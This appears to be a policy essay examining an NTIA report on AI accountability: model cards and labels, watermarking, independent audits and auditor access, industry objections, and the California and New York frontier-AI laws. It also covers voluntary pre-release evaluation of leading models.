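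A model card sets out a model's intended uses, its performance for different groups of people, the data behind it and its known limits. A system card covers a whole product, which may combine several models with other software. A datasheet describes a set of training data, including how it was collected and what it is suitable for. Developers often say their model cards follow a template that Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019.

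Goodman found that the cards still vary widely. Meta's card for its first LLaMA model listed the share of training data from each source, including 67% from CCNet, a filtered collection of web pages, and 4.5% from the code-sharing site GitHub. The card for LLaMA 2 mentioned only a new mix of publicly available data. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 withheld the model's size, its training method and the make-up of its data. When a card leaves something out, readers can't tell whether the company is hiding it or doesn't know.

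Two other commenters in the same footnote, the Centre for Information Policy Leadership and Data & Society, blamed the lack of common standards and binding rules. The Berkeley complaint is different, and standardisation alone wouldn't resolve it. If every company that sells tenant-screening software filled in the same 40-page card, a landlord's lawyer could compare the products, but a woman turned down for a flat might still not know that software had scored her, or which record had counted against her. She needs a short, plain explanation and a way to challenge the result. The landlord needs error rates, and a regulator may need the test data.

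Recommendation 2 covers both complaints. Goodman wants a standard baseline of information, written in plain language, with different versions for different readers. One version could be a "nutrition label" that summarizes the main facts so people can compare products.

If the comment is CLTC's, NTIA cited CLTC on this point and adopted the idea, but it also had other sources for it. The White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* had called for plain-language notices in October 2022, and several commenters proposed labels. Goodman left the details to work led by NIST. In 2025, NIST began drafting a proposed standard for documenting models and datasets.

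People may also want to know whether AI produced a picture or text. Goodman describes two main techniques. A publisher can attach a digital signature that records where a file came from, but the content can circulate without it. A watermark changes the content itself, for example by making a language model choose certain words more often, so every copy includes it. However, the detector may give only a probability, and developers of open-source models can leave the watermark out. Recommendation 5 therefore includes research on more durable methods.

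### What an audit would check

The simplest audit tests whether a company's claims are true. The answer is often yes or no, and consumer protection law already provides remedies for false claims. In 2015, the Federal Trade Commission brought a case against sellers of phone apps that claimed to detect melanoma from photographs of moles. But a company can pass this sort of audit by claiming very little.

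Goodman therefore wants audits to apply outside criteria too. Her list includes whether the company has reduced risks to an acceptable level, whether its data is good enough, and whether someone with real authority who didn't build the system has reviewed it. These are better questions, but an auditor can't answer the first without a limit on acceptable risk, which NIST's framework doesn't set.

She treats financial auditing as the obvious model. A company's managers make claims about its accounts and internal controls, and an independent accountant checks them. After Enron collapsed, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002 to register audit firms, inspect their work and punish misconduct. Some comments suggested a similar board for AI, which would train auditors, assess their qualifications and rule on conflicts of interest.

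Recommendation 1 is much milder. It proposes guidelines, probably with certification for auditors. Goodman warns that overly strict certification could shrink an already small supply of auditors.

The report sets no timetable for repeat audits, though Goodman wants evaluation to continue throughout a system's life. Resolution Economics, a consulting firm, suggested a new audit after every major update to an algorithm. This is manageable for a hiring tool that changes once a year, but a chatbot that changes every month would be under audit almost constantly.

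### How much auditors need to see

How much access an auditor needs depends on the question. A researcher testing whether a lender's software discriminates may need only the applications and the resulting decisions. But testers who want to find out what a criminal could do with a stolen language model need nearly the same access the thief would have, including the weights. ARC pointed to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which places a team inside every major bank in the city.

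Outsiders with access may leak trade secrets or personal data, and researchers who collect data without permission may be sued for breach of contract or copyright. Goodman wants government to help build tools that give vetted evaluators access while limiting what they can copy. She also says some red-teamers may have to sign non-disclosure agreements, which could keep their findings from the public.

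Such requests were common in other academic comments. *Responses to NTIA's Request for Comment on AI Accountability Policy* (Bommasani, 2023) presented a joint response from Stanford and Princeton scholars. According to Goodman, the Stanford comment proposed mandatory researcher access to foundation models, though with the provider's consent, which rather weakens the requirement. The AI Policy and Governance Working Group wanted access for qualified researchers, government credentials for auditors and legal protection for people who conduct audits in good faith. In a further comment, Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (Princeton CITP, 2023) listed multiple, overlapping accountability mechanisms as the first of its three principles.

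If CLTC asked for outside audits or better access, it was one of many commenters to do so. The complaint about unreadable model cards is more distinctive. The influence of the Working Group's proposal for a public registry of audit reports is clearer. Goodman quotes it, credits the group by name and lists a registry of audits among the possible tasks under recommendation 7. The group also wanted legal protection for researchers, but Goodman only calls for further study of it.

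### The objections

The shortage of agreed standards was also the most common objection to audits. TechNet, a technology trade association, called mandatory outside audits premature, and the HR Policy Association said that employers had no mature standard for testing bias. PwC, which sells audits, warned that without agreed standards, readers can't tell how much work an auditor did.

Companies are already commissioning evaluations, so Goodman doesn't think auditors should wait for standards. She wants them to publish their methods and explain why they count as independent. Other experts could then criticise an audit, but a small business choosing between two products would still have no easy way to tell which audit was better.

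A second worry is that auditors will go easy on the companies that pay them. The Center for Democracy & Technology argued that AI companies may avoid hiring rigorous auditors. Goodman suggests formal independence rules, more federal support for outside evaluators and enough government expertise to check their work. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, an auditor's independence already depends partly on what other services it has sold to the same platform in the previous 12 months. But stricter independence rules would exclude some auditors. GovAI told NTIA that only a few people and organisations could audit the most advanced models, and Anthropic said that most red-teaming talent worked inside private AI labs.

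Audits can also become box-ticking. In a 2023 article, Goodman and Julia Trehu coined the term "audit-washing" for weak audits that make a system look better than it is. To counter this, she calls in the NTIA report for substantive audit criteria and for regulators to keep doing their own inspections alongside private audits.

The last objection is that audits are expensive. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce put the cost of one at hundreds of thousands of dollars, and critics add that a company could have spent the money on engineering. A start-up that pays $300,000 for an audit might instead have hired an engineer or two to fix the faults that the auditor only describes. But engineers can't fix faults they haven't noticed, and companies have an incentive not to look hard for them.

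The Certification Working Group replied that audits are cheap compared with the cost of developing AI. That is surely true for a company that spends $100 million training a model, but less so for a ten-person firm. Goodman suggests cutting the cost by building on companies' internal assessments and letting auditors ask specific questions instead of collecting all the underlying data. Linking audits to risk would also spare many small firms.

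### What NTIA would make compulsory

Recommendation 6, on independent evaluations, is weaker than the analysis behind it. In the body of the report, Goodman writes that audits are probably appropriate for any high-risk model or application, and that government should require them for designated high-risk systems where regulators have the authority. But the executive summary recommends mandatory evaluation or certification of high-risk systems only "in some circumstances".

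Those three words give agencies a lot of discretion. An agency could decide that a system is high-risk and still not require an audit, perhaps because no suitable auditor exists or the company's own assessment seems good enough. The report doesn't specify which circumstances count. Agencies also need legal authority. Some regulators can already demand evidence about products in their own sectors, but in 2024 no federal agency had a general power to inspect a chatbot before its release, and Congress would have to grant one.

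The recommendations on support are more concrete. Under recommendation 4, government would also hire specialists and fund red teams through prizes and bounties. Goodman also wanted Congress to fund the US AI Safety Institute, which NIST had just set up, and to establish a National AI Research Resource, a shared pool of computing power and data for researchers. These measures and the research under recommendation 5 directly address the shortage of auditors. An agency can begin some of these measures without new regulatory powers.

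Under Recommendation 7, government "could" maintain registries of high-risk deployments, incidents and audits. The incident registry is modeled on aviation, where pilots and others report safety problems before they cause a crash. An AI registry could similarly show that ten hospitals had run into the same fault, which each might otherwise treat as a local glitch. Goodman warns that loose definitions could bury the registry in trivial reports and that detailed entries could show attackers where a system is weak.

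### What became law

Congress does not appear to have passed a general requirement to audit AI systems. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would require developers of advanced models to take part in a federal testing programme before release. The bill would have gone further than recommendation 6.

California and New York have passed laws on the most advanced AI models. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, uses similar thresholds.

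| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Public disclosure | A safety framework, and a report with each new model | A safety framework, and a report with each new model |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Authority that receives the reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
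| Independent audit | Not required | Not required |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

California law requires a large developer's framework to explain how it assesses catastrophic risks, defined as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. When it releases a model, the developer must summarise its risk assessments and disclose how far it involved outside evaluators. A company that used none can comply by reporting that. An earlier draft would have required annual independent audits from 2030, but legislators dropped the requirement before passing the bill.

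Both laws put part of NTIA's disclosure agenda into practice, and their incident reports resemble a small version of the registry in recommendation 7. But the laws cover only a few companies and mostly the most serious risks. They don't help the woman turned down for a flat, and they don't clearly address the complaint in footnote 113, since a safety framework is another long technical document.

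New York City's law on hiring tools requires annual independent audits with published summaries, but its results are discouraging. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers soon after enforcement began in 2023 and found published audits from only 18. Some of the others may not have used such tools. But the law lets employers decide whether it covers their software, so outsiders can't easily tell which employers are exempt and which are ignoring the law.

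### Independent evaluation of leading models

Outside testing of the most capable models has grown since 2023, mainly through voluntary agreements. ARC's evaluation team became a separate non-profit, METR, which tests how well models carry out long tasks on their own. Apollo Research looks for deception and similar behaviour. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation also test models, sometimes before release. The US center was called the US AI Safety Institute until the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025.

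A developer typically gives evaluators access to a model for a limited period and agrees with them on what they may publish. It can show them internal information that outsiders couldn't otherwise get, but it can also withhold information or redact the findings. In the United States, the developer normally decides whether to release the model, regardless of what the evaluators conclude. This is more scrutiny than most companies accepted when NTIA asked for comments, but much less than a financial audit, which a company can't simply decline.

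The EU has moved closer to requiring independent evaluations. Its AI Act obliges developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. A code of practice from July 2025, which companies can sign to help show that they comply, calls for independent outside evaluators. Signatories don't need them if a model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they can't find qualified evaluators.
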